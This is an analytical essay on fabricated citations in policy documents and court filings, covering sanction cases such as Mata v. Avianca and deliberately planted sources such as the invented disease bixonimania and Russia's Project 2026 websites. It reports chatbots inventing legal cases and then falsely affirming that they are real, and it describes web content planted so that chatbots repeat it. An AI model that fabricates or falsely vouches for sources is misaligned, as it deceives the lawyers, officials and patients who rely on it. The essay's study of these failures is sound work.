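The judge, Laura Provinzino, refused, and excluded the declaration on 10 January 2025. She found Hancock's explanation plausible and did not fault him for using AI in research. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and courts depend on experts to take that seriously. It troubled her that he had taken less care over it than over his academic articles, where he normally checked citations with reference software. She wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court". She suggested that lawyers may now need to ask their witnesses whether they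 used AI and how they checked the results.

Replacing two citations would have corrected the declaration's references but would not have restored the judge's trust in the expert who wrote it. Her reasoning seems fair for expert evidence, because a judge who is not a specialist has to rely on the expert's care for everything she cannot check herself. It applies less well to a policy draft, because readers can look up the sources and judge the arguments themselves.

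Minnesota still won that round of the case. On the same day it lost the declaration, Provinzino declined to suspend the law, for reasons unrelated to Hancock. She thought that the law did not cover Kohls's videos because he labelled them as parody, and that Franson had waited too long to ask for an urgent order.

### The Canadian report on schools

The Canadian education report that cited a non-existent film came from the Education Accord of Newfoundland and Labrador, which the province set up to plan the next ten years of its school system. Two professors at Memorial University led the project, and the province released the report in August 2025. The report is separate from the health workforce plan that Deloitte wrote for the same province.

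One of the report's 110 recommendations is that the province should teach pupils and teachers about AI, including its ethics and responsible use. CBC News found at least 15 citations in the report to sources that do not seem to exist. The provincial education department acknowledged a small number of potential errors in the citations and said it would correct the online version.

The story became popular because of the contrast between the recommendation to teach pupils about AI and the false references. Those references do little to weaken the case for the recommendation. The best-known one, the film *Schoolyard Games*, has no obvious connection with AI. If a chatbot did invent the sources, the episode is a reasonable argument for teaching pupils about AI.

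### What these cases do to debate about AI rules

None of these three cases shows a false source persuading a government to adopt a rule that it would otherwise have rejected. South Africa's proposals did not cite the false articles, and Minnesota had passed its law before Hancock wrote his declaration. The Minnesota case does show that invented research can enter an argument for an AI rule at a point where the argument depends on evidence, but it is still conjecture that such research has changed a decision about AI.

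There is better evidence that false sources discredit the people and documents that use them. Provinzino disregarded everything Hancock wrote, including whatever was accurate. In South Africa, TechCentral's *The AI policy that AI broke* describes "outrage, mockery and political point-scoring". Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee, joked that the department should write the next version "without using ChatGPT this time". Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *ANC wants Malatsi dragged to Parly over botched draft AI policy* that the African National Congress, which governs in coalition with Malatsi's party and competes with it at elections, demanded that he answer to Parliament. Months later, Malisa-van der Walt (2026) argued in *Credibility is the real challenge facing South Africa’s AI policy* that the revised draft still had to win back public trust.

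These reactions show that the affair embarrassed the minister and his department, but not that fewer South Africans now want an AI ombudsperson. There seems to be no poll on that question. It is also debatable how many of the proposals were sound. The department had left several basic choices open, including whether to rely on broad principles or write new laws. It proposed an "AI Regulatory Authority" in one section and an "AI Regulatory Council" in the next, without explaining whether they were the same body. TechCentral saw the withdrawal as a chance to write a more practical policy.

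Delay is the best documented effect, at least in South Africa. Whether the delay does harm depends on what happens in the meantime and whether the new draft is better. Opponents of regulation might welcome the extra time, but there is no sign that any of them helped expose the references.

People may also use these scandals as an excuse to dismiss genuine evidence as invented. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for a similar benefit that deepfakes give dishonest people, who can call a real recording fake because the public knows that deepfakes exist. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the idea in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw a politician's response. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation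 kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. These false claims worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video.

Policy evidence is mostly written, so the result gives some reason for concern. But a reader can look up a cited study much more easily than a voter can investigate a scandal. This effect is conjecture for AI policy, because the experiments did not involve references and there is no well-known case of a politician or company defeating a proposed AI rule by falsely claiming that its evidence was invented.

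Honest mistakes could do similar damage. Badalova and Mayr found that checking software often flags sound references, so a campaigner who ran it on an opponent's report could unknowingly publish a long list of "fake" sources that were mostly real. Schutters' claim about the "Müller Schmidt" paper shows how an error in the coverage can make a document look worse than it is. The claim cannot have caused the withdrawal, because it appeared afterwards.

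### Did public scrutiny work?

The South African case was arguably a success, because governments publish drafts so that outsiders can find mistakes before a policy takes effect. Journalists reported the mistakes in this draft within 15 days, and the minister acted a day later. Nobody had to obey a rule based on the draft, which the department called a "point of departure". The public consultation in Tromsø worked the same way.

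This is a good argument for publishing drafts with full reference lists, but a weaker defence of the department, because the draft had already gone through the department, the minister and Cabinet, apparently without anyone checking the list. Apart from the 28 submissions, there were only 39 references to look up. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken six and a half hours, compared with a delay of at least eleven months.

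Scrutiny also depends on somebody wanting to check the references. Invented sources in an AI policy make an unusually good news story, and a draft on fisheries or pensions might not get the same attention. Nobody can say how often outsiders miss false references, because the known cases are the ones somebody caught.

News24 mainly checked whether the cited articles existed, and no one seems to have published a check of whether the genuine sources support the text. For example, the department's footnote for its definition of machine learning cites a paper on forecasting electricity consumption from meter data. That paper may well contain a usable definition, but checking that it exists doesn't confirm this.

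## Courts, sanctions and false precedents

By the time South Africa withdrew its draft policy, judges had spent almost three years punishing lawyers for citing invented sources. The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, began in New York as a passenger's injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for precedents, the earlier rulings that guide or bind a court. They cited at least six that did not exist. Elrod (2026) points out in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that one of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real judge, Elrod's colleague Patrick Higginbotham, among its authors.

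Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that it was, and that his other cases were in Westlaw and Lexis, the two main databases of American law. A search of either database would have shown him that the answer was false. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, he and his colleague stood by them and submitted purported copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Ebba Busch's staff later made the same circular check as Schwartz, asking a chatbot to confirm a quotation it had supplied.

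American federal rules require the lawyer who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into whether existing law supports it. On 22 June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 for failing to do so. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented ruling. Castel found bad faith largely because of what they did after others questioned the cases.

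### Sanctions since *Mata*

In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Lawyers kept making it, and judges have since tried a wider range of penalties.

| Case | Conduct | Sanction | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, June 2023 | Cited invented rulings and submitted false copies | $5,000 | Bad faith once challenged |
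| *Ayinde*, England, June 2025 | Cited five invented cases; in a linked case, 18 | Referral to professional regulators | Guidance to lawyers had not been enough |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, July 2025 | Cited invented cases supplied by ChatGPT | Public reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the state bar | Fines had not deterred others |
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, federal appeals court, February 2026 | 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements | $2,500 | Evasive answers |
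| *Whiting v. City of Athens*, federal appeals court, March 2026 | More than two dozen false citations and misstatements | $15,000 each, the opponents' legal fees and double costs | Smaller fines had been inadequate |
| *LNU v. Blanche*, federal appeals court, June 2026 | Cited two invented cases and called them typing errors | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court | Repeated lack of candour |
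| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi, June 2026 | Both sides cited invented cases | Removal of all four lawyers | Blind reliance on technology |

Fines have not risen steadily. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026. It found a sum of money in 158 of the 587 cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, in Oregon. These sums include both fines and orders to pay the other side's fees. The larger change is that judges now use penalties that interrupt a lawyer's work. In *Withers*, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the judge also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in any case in her district for two years.

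England's High Court considered two cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor relied on research by his client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court thought the barrister's conduct serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, which can end in prison, but decided against them and said its leniency was not a precedent.

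The largest of the American appellate fines came in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), a dispute over a town's fireworks show. The court ordered the two lawyers to explain how they had checked their citations and whether they had used AI. They refused, calling the order void because a clerk had signed it. Bush counts that refusal against them, along with their earlier punishments for dishonesty towards courts. One of them was already serving a five-year suspension from a federal trial court. Bush adds that the court could have punished them much more severely, citing *Johnson v. Dunn* as an example.

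In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), a Ninth Circuit asylum case, two lawyers' attempts to explain away false citations were a larger part of the offence than the citations. Their brief cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The lawyers called these "typographical errors" and asked to correct them to *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, which are real cases but have different volume and page numbers and do not support most of the points they were cited for. The judges concluded that the lawyers had chosen similar names to hide where the errors came from. At the hearing, one of the lawyers told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that it was "possible". Law graduates without a licence wrote the firm's briefs, and no licensed lawyer had read the cases.

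Both the Ninth Circuit and Elrod write that a prompt and honest explanation might have earned a lighter penalty. That gives lawyers who discover a false citation a good reason to report it. It also makes the size of a penalty a poor measure of the harm the citation did. The lawyer in *Fletcher* made 21 serious errors, while the opening brief in *LNU* had two invented cases and two false quotations. She paid the same as each lawyer in *LNU* but, unlike them, kept her right to appear.

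Clients can still win when their lawyers cite invented authorities. The asylum seekers in *LNU* won their petition, and the appeal in *Fletcher* succeeded too. But in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out the husband's brief and dismissed his appeal.

Lawyers have also submitted invented evidence. *Un avocat a été sanctionné pour avoir présenté un faux témoignage* describes a murder appeal in New Mexico in which a defence lawyer gave ChatGPT a transcript and other documents to summarise. His brief then relied on testimony that ChatGPT had made up. The state's supreme court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt.

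### What Charlotin's count can show

Charlotin began collecting cases in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was on the problem, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, gives his start date as April 2023, but that is the date of the earliest case in the database.

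To qualify, a decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing remark, and the court must find or imply that somebody relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. The hallucinated material may be an invented case, a false quotation or a real case that does not support the argument. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, and calls these a judgement call.

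The total therefore counts neither invented cases nor punishments. Some entries record only a warning. Vaquill AI found a professional sanction recorded in 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, about a fifth.

The database also cannot show how often lawyers cite invented sources, because it omits filings where nobody noticed them and filings where the judge noticed but wrote nothing. Comparisons between countries are unreliable too. About two thirds of the entries come from the United States, where court records are easier to search. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October only by including suspected ones.

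Westlaw and Lexis offer a rough check on Charlotin's count of American cases because both attach a notice to rulings that discuss unverifiable citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found 797 such notices on Westlaw and 889 on Lexis in early June, when Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases. The totals are close enough to suggest that his count of written decisions is sound. But all three include only cases in which a court wrote about the problem, so their agreement is not evidence that undetected cases are rare.

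Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, "all things considered". That may be right, given how many documents courts receive, but his database is not enough to tell. Nobody has audited legal filings in bulk the way Zhao and colleagues audited scholarly papers.

### When a judge repeats an invented case

In Georgia, a lawyer, an opponent and a judge all failed to catch invented precedents. A woman asked a court to reopen her divorce because her husband had not properly notified her of the case. He had used "service by publication", which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers. His lawyer opposed her request by citing fictitious cases, and the trial judge cited two of them in the order refusing it (Freed, 2025, *Georgia court confronts lawyers’ apparent use of AI*).

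According to the order, the husband's lawyer had prepared it. American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, so the judge may have adopted the citations without looking them up. The appeals court did not establish how the citations got into the order.

The wife appealed, and the husband's lawyer cited further invented cases in reply, including one to support a demand that the wife pay his legal fees. On 30 June 2025, the appeals court vacated the order in *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) and sent the case back for a new hearing. Vacating an order cancels it without deciding who was right, so the husband could still win with real cases. The court also fined his lawyer $2,500.

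George contrasts security assessments with court rulings, which an appeal can undo. *Shahid* supports this contrast, but the remedy there depended on the wife appealing. If she had lacked the money or patience, an order based on nonexistent cases would have remained in force.

Within a month, two federal judges had withdrawn their own rulings. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had attributed false quotations to real cases in a dispute between a drug company and its shareholders. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had issued an order about the state's ban on diversity programmes that named people who were not parties to the case. Both later told a US senator that an intern in Neals's office and a law clerk in Wingate's had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Like Mediahuis and West Midlands Police, both offices had review procedures, but staff bypassed them.

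A false precedent can do more harm in a judge's order than in a brief, because other lawyers may cite the order. The risk is higher for the opinions of federal judges, which lawyers routinely search for and cite, than for a trial judge's order in a Georgia divorce, which few people will read and which binds no other court.

*Varghese* is the best-documented test of whether a false precedent spreads in this way. Castel attached a copy to his ruling in *Mata* as a warning, marked so that nobody would cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis nevertheless imported the full text and added links to the citations inside it, which led to other invented cases. Within days both had replaced the text with an image that searches could not match. Three years later, other courts had cited *Mata* nearly 300 times. Only one had cited *Varghese*, when Elrod was explaining the danger.

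This is a much better result than Google Scholar's with "Education governance and datafication", but *Varghese* was an easy test because Castel had declared it false. When an order like the one in *Shahid* cites an invented case, a legal database has no reason to remove the link or add a notice until somebody discovers that the case is false.

False citations stay in the text of a ruling even when a database adds a notice, because they are part of the official record. According to the editor's note on Masteller (2025), in *Mundy v. Clickstop, Inc*, Westlaw has kept the invalid citations but removed any links from them. A person will see the note at the top, but an AI tool that retrieves a single paragraph might not. Westlaw and Lexis have also occasionally linked an invented case to the real one printed at the same volume and page, much as a citation index does when it matches too loosely.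 Lexis is introducing a system to prevent this.

Two Ninth Circuit briefs from one law firm provide clearer evidence of a false precedent spreading. Both cited "Eduardo v. Garland", with the same volume, page and year. Models rarely repeated an invention in Topaz and colleagues' tests, so somebody at the firm probably copied it from one brief to the other. Briefs can also make an invented case look real in a search. When the judges in *Whiting* searched Westlaw for "Berg v. Knox County", the only source citing a decision of their court by that name was the brief they were checking.

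### An invented case with no known origin

On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*, in which the defence brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked enough, but could not explain how they got into the brief. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), she said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court removed the citations and the arguments attached to them and referred her for possible discipline, but did not determine where the citations came from.

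Her denial covers the writing but not necessarily the research. Someone could have found the cases with a chatbot, or copied them from a document written with a chatbot's help, without the lawyer knowing. A person could also have mixed up two real cases. The court did not need to choose between these explanations, because a lawyer must check citations whatever their source.

The same court had recently dealt with a false denial in *Prososki*, where a judge asked the husband's lawyer directly whether he had used AI. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* reports that he said no, admitted days later that he had, and was soon suspended indefinitely while disciplinary proceedings continued. A lawyer's denial is therefore weak evidence, but *Prososki* does not show that the lawyer in *Smith* was lying.

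This uncertainty matters when counting AI errors. A tracker run by the company Axis Intelligence listed *Smith* among 48 incidents involving language models, although its published rules exclude rulings that don't settle where the false citations came from. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still named generative AI as the system responsible, so it in effect miscited the ruling.

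Many attributions in Charlotin's database are also uncertain, though it is more open about them. Vaquill AI found no named tool in 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product made for the legal profession. *Whiting* is one of the most severe rulings on false citations, but LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations in that case.

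The origin of a false citation is mostly irrelevant to punishment. The Ninth Circuit holds that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file a brief, not when they research or draft it, so it doesn't matter whether AI or a person invented the case. However, a lawyer who knows that AI was the source has to say so. Courts can therefore act without a forensic investigation, but this means their rulings are often poor evidence of how a false citation came about.

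### Do penalties deter lawyers?

In a Nevada case, lawyers failed to fix false citations even after an opponent pointed them out. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, were suing several brothels on behalf of a woman. After the judge dismissed some claims, they filed a motion asking him to reconsider. Their local colleague had used AI for the motion, and one defendant listed the false citations in its response. According to Judge Andrew Gordon, whom Masnick quotes in *ai hallucinations*, the lawyers neither withdrew nor corrected the motion, and their reply contained more misquotations. About a month after the defendant pointed those out, the lawyers filed an amended motion, which still cited one case that does not exist and another that does not address the point.

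The passages Masnick quotes indicate that false citations from the original brief remained in the corrected one, which is slightly different from his headline's claim that it "Had More Fake Cases". Gordon struck out the filings, refused to reconsider, and ordered the group and the local lawyer's firm to pay the defendant's legal fees.

One of the lawyers told Gordon that the argument stood "even without those cases", much as the White House and Deloitte had defended their reports. But the two citations supported a central claim, that a contract made under threat is void from the start, and the group's new local lawyer admitted that he could find no Nevada law supporting it. Bush quotes a California ruling in which the court said that AI is more likely to invent a case when few or no real ones fit the request. A false citation can therefore be a sign that the argument itself is weak, which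 deleting the citation does not fix.

The Nevada lawyers did not check every case, even though they had a specific warning, an opponent watching and a judge who would read the amended motion. A fine imposed on a stranger in another state seems unlikely to have more effect. Penalties have not always deterred the lawyers who received them, either. In June 2025 a federal judge sanctioned the lawyer in *Fletcher* for recklessness, without a fine, and said he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence, but within months she filed the brief with 21 errors.

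These examples are a biased sample, because they exclude lawyers who heeded the warning. The overall numbers are a better test, and they began to fall in 2026. Robert reports that Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November, Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter. At that pace the quarter would end with about 200, though later additions will probably raise the figure. In February, Elrod had described the problem as "getting worse—not better", which was true of the preceding years.

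Deterrence could explain some of the fall, but Charlotin attributes it mainly to better AI models and tools. Judges may also have grown tired of writing about false citations. The effect of recent penalties is hard to judge because a ruling can come long after the brief. The judges in *LNU* heard argument in October 2025 and imposed sanctions in June 2026. Many decisions in this year's count therefore concern briefs that lawyers filed before the harsher rulings.

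Part of the fall may come from a change in the type of error. Elrod observes that the errors are now often false quotations from real cases, or false statements about them, which are harder to notice than a case that doesn't exist. The Ninth Circuit thinks such errors may prove more dangerous in the long run. It cites tests from 2024 in which AI research tools made for lawyers gave wrong or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The tools have had two years to change since then, and nobody seems to have repeated the tests independently.

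Modest fines might have little effect because checking citations can cost a lawyer more than the expected fine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking every case in a brief takes five hours, worth $300 each, and that a lawyer who skips the check has a one in ten chance of a $3,000 fine. The check costs $1,500 and the expected fine is $300. The fine would have to rise to $15,000 to make the two equal. A suspension changes the calculation much more, because it can cost months of income, and so does a higher chance of detection. Most lawyers also care about their reputation and their clients, but the example helps explain why judges who want to deter carelessness have moved beyond fines.

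Some courts have tried rules instead. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. The federal appeals court that decided *Fletcher* had considered a certificate about AI use in 2024 but rejected it after lawyers and academics commented that existing rules already required accuracy. The certificate would have added little to the legal duty, but it might have reminded a hurried lawyer of that duty when filing, and a false certificate would have been easy to punish.

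### Why courts catch so many

Courts probably detect invented sources more often than journals or government departments do, because each case has an opponent who benefits from finding them. In *Mundy*, a product liability case in Nebraska, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed his briefs on 28 July 2025. By 1 August, the defendant's lawyers had reported that they could not find two of the cases he cited. He answered a separate challenge to a quotation by attaching the ruling to prove that it existed. The ruling was real but did not contain the words he had quoted.

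Opposing lawyers sometimes miss invented cases. The US government's lawyers did not mention the two in *LNU*, and in *Withers* both sides cited invented cases. Judges and their staff are a second check, because they have to read the precedents to decide the case. In *Whiting*, a footnote in the city's brief raised the first suspicion, and the judges then checked every citation themselves.

Checking whether a cited case exists is fairly quick. An American citation gives the volume and page of a published series of rulings, so a reader knows exactly where to look. The brief in *Whiting* cited "Jones v. Hamilton County" at volume 29, page 647, of the current series of federal appeals rulings, but that page is part of a ruling on a dispute between bakeries in another part of the country. A court can also search its own archive for a decision it is supposed to have made, which is close to conclusive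 because court archives have fewer gaps than scholarly catalogues.

This advantage applies mainly to invented cases. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* points out that a database lookup can find non-existent cases and mismatched names, but finding misquotations and misused precedents requires the text of the rulings.

Personal responsibility also helps, because a named lawyer signs each filing and can lose money or the right to practise. Nobody signed the reference lists in Tromsø or South Africa, and the judge who paused the US health department's grant policy penalised nobody for its citations. Even so, the lawyer who signed the brief in *LNU* admitted that he and his colleague did "not normally vet citations". But a signature gives the court someone to question, and much of what is known about how the false cases got into filings comes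 from that questioning.

### People without lawyers

By Vaquill AI's count, 885 of Charlotin's 1,492 American cases, or 59%, involve people representing themselves. Many cannot afford a lawyer or a Westlaw subscription, and a chatbot may be the only legal help they have. They have no professional training in their duties, and the penalties that seem most likely to deter lawyers do not apply to them because they have no licence to suspend.

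Judges have responded to invented citations in very different ways. An appeal court in Western Australia dismissed a man's appeal in 2023 after he cited fictitious authorities, but imposed no other penalty. The same year, a judge in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's costs. In Mississippi, a man who sued Amazon had to pay what the company spent responding to his invented citations.

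There is a good argument for that last approach. An opponent pays to look for cases that do not exist, whether a lawyer or an amateur cited them, and the opponent may be as poor as the amateur. But a large bill could discourage people with genuine claims from going to court. Limiting payment to the cost of checking the false citations, as in the Amazon case, reduces that risk.

Courts should also consider what the person knew. The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026) describes a man who represented himself in a dispute over the division of assets after his divorce. He cited four non-existent rulings from ChatGPT, two of them supposedly by the Supreme Court of Canada. He had no legal training, but a lawyer he consulted told him that the cases did not exist, and he filed his arguments anyway. The Quebec Court of Appeal ordered him to pay his former wife $1,000.

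## False sources planted on purpose

In most of the cases so far, a language model invented a source and someone published it without checking. Some people instead invent a source and put it on the web for chatbots to repeat. A planted source makes it easier to trace how a falsehood spreads through chatbots, because the inventor knows what was false and when it first appeared.

### A disease called bixonimania

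Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, teaches students how companies build language models. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, a disease in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. She told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that she wanted an example her students could follow from a first mention on the web to a chatbot's answer. She gave the disease a fake researcher at a fake university because she expected AI systems to treat both as credible.

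The team published two blog posts and two preprints. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) put the prevalence at about one person in 90,000. *Bixonimania* (2024) described a trial in which volunteers spent up to 12 hours a day near a blue lamp. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The description of the trial contains many other warnings that the work is fake.

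| Part of the preprint | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Title | A trial "with an r-BS design" |
| Abstract | Skin types Q and Z, on a scale that really runs from I to VI |
| Abstract | "Blue" light of 500–700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red |
| Methods | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
| Funding | The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery" |
| References | Two papers from 2023 about a disease invented in 2024 |

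The wavelengths may be a mistake, but the rest is clearly deliberate. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports, citing *Nature*, that at least one preprint also contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". That sentence isn't in the description of the trial, so it must have been in the other preprint. The clearest jokes come after the abstract. A dermatologist would notice skin type Q in the abstract, but most other people, and a chatbot whose search returned only the abstract, would need the rest of the paper to tell that it was fake.

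In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said that excessive blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström began with symptoms alone, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. Neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine reports how many questions the team asked, so their accounts don't show how often the chatbots treated the disease as real.

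Chatbots that described the disease in April had very probably found it through web search, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March, the first preprint appeared on 26 April, and developers usually need months to train and release a model. Osmanovic Thunström explains the result partly through training data, especially Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Chatbots may have learned about the disease that way later, but the April answers aren't evidence of that.

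The test was also easy for a false source to pass. Nobody had used the word "bixonimania" before, so a search for it could find only the team's own pages. A false claim about conjunctivitis would have had to compete with thousands of genuine articles. The published accounts mention no control, such as a second invented disease with no web pages, which would have shown how readily the chatbots made up answers about any strange medical word. Gemini's mention of blue light does suggest that it had found the planted pages, unless the question had already supplied that detail.

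### The dermatologists who cited it

Bixonimania also got into a peer-reviewed journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on a study of 250 patients in India with dark skin around the eyes. It calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites the preprint about the trial. The reference list gives the preprint's full title, including the words "r-BS design".

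The researchers had found that patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours in front of screens, compared with 3.1 for mild cases, and the invented disease offered a possible explanation. Nobody has established whether a chatbot suggested the preprint or the researchers found it themselves. Either way, probably no one read its methods closely.

The large audits of reference lists would have counted this citation as sound, because the preprint existed and had a working link and a permanent identifier. An editor would have had to open the preprint to discover that its contents were invented.

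Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, since a search could now return a journal article as well as the preprints, and the article would look like independent confirmation. But she doesn't describe comparing the chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared.

The journal *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it and a week before *Nature* reported the experiment. Topaz, who prefers corrections for papers with only one or two false references, might have thought a correction enough here, because the article's patients and measurements did not depend on the preprint. The preprint server withdrew the account of the trial on 10 April. Its notice still lists Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024) as authors and gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content".

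After the *Nature* article, several chatbots began to describe the disease as fake. This may be only because searches now find reports that it was invented, as they do for Williamson's non-existent paper. Chatbots would not make the same correction for an invented disease without a famous debunking.

Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted doctors and patients to limit possible harm. Even so, the invented disease stayed in the medical literature for more than a year. It was fairly harmless, with no dangerous treatment attached, but the same method would work for someone selling a cure.

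### Russia's Project 2026

Governments have tried to influence chatbots too. The United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, for supporting disinformation directed by the Kremlin. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), written for Bloomberg, examines 73 leaked files from the company. The files describe Project 2026, a plan for a network of websites meant to shape what people find through search engines and chatbots. The plan included fake think tanks and imitations of Wikipedia and news outlets.

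European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine. Bloomberg also used old internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in leaked screenshots had existed. That is good evidence that the agency was building something, but weak evidence that it worked.

| Project | Plan or claim in the files | What Bloomberg found |
|---|---|---|
| German reference site | 200,000 pages created; goals of editing 100 articles and "training" six AI platforms each month | The files do not name the sites |
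| Armenian copy of Wikipedia | Invented crimes by a leading politician; 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Wikipedia |
| Fake think tanks | Fill the web with Kremlin-friendly material | A "World Center for Strategic Studies" that rewrites real research |
| False story about the Ukrainian president buying flats in Dubai | 86 million views | No independent count |

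The evidence connecting the three Armenian sites to the agency is circumstantial. The agency's proposal called for hosting in Turkey, and the company that hosted one of the sites had an office there. Websites run by a group working with the agency also credited pictures to that site. But the three sites were registered in January 2026, and the proposal is dated 14 April. The hosting provider suspended all three on 9 June, two days after Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan decisively won an election. The result doesn't show how much influence the sites had, since he might have won by more without them.

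It is unclear what the agency meant by "training" six AI platforms a month. It can't retrain another company's model directly. It may have hoped that developers would collect its articles as training data or that chatbots would find them in searches. Its staff could also have pasted articles into chatbots and called that training, but pasting normally doesn't change the answers other people get.

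The agency also had a reason to exaggerate. In the leaked chats, an official from the Kremlin's information directorate discusses the agency's funding and approvals, so the performance figures may have been partly a sales pitch. By the agency's count, 10 million of the 86 million views of the Dubai story came from 19 "project contractors" who shared it. The remaining 76 million are views on social media, which don't measure the story's effect on chatbots.

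The think tank's method is easier to judge because Bloomberg could compare its work with the original. One of the think tank's articles summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concluded that Europe faced an economic and political crisis, but the paper reached no such conclusion. This is a deliberately unfaithful citation, and a reader who checked only that the paper existed would have been reassured.

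### An institute with borrowed experts

The International Burke Institute described itself as an expert community based in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars, including Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) says that people very likely based in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote the institute while hiding their location. OpenAI banned their accounts.

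OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One was a Migration Policy Institute article, which the site credited to an Australian professor of food science. A search for her name would have found a real academic, and a search for the article would have found genuine research, but she had not written it. Searching for a sentence from the article, or asking the professor, would have exposed the false attribution.

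In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt reports that the institute also listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The institute's site claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The institute disputed the press coverage in an unsigned statement that did not address UNICEF's denial.

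The summary above Brandt's article says the operation "used ChatGPT to build" the institute, but according to OpenAI, its models wrote posts and comments, while the articles and country reports on the website came from elsewhere. OpenAI has information only about its own models, so another company's AI may have helped. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but could not tell how they were related to the operators in Russia.

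Most of the posts had few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of the third of six categories on a scale of how widely such operations spread. Brandt reports that, according to Meta, the operators also tried to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic platforms, much as Osmanovic Thunström had done. These attempts may matter more for chatbots than the posts do.

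### What nobody measured

Neither Baker and Bengani nor OpenAI tested whether chatbots repeated the planted material. The number of people who saw it is a poor substitute for that test, because a chatbot can find a page that hardly anyone has read. Chatbots repeated bixonimania after it appeared in only two blog posts and two preprints.

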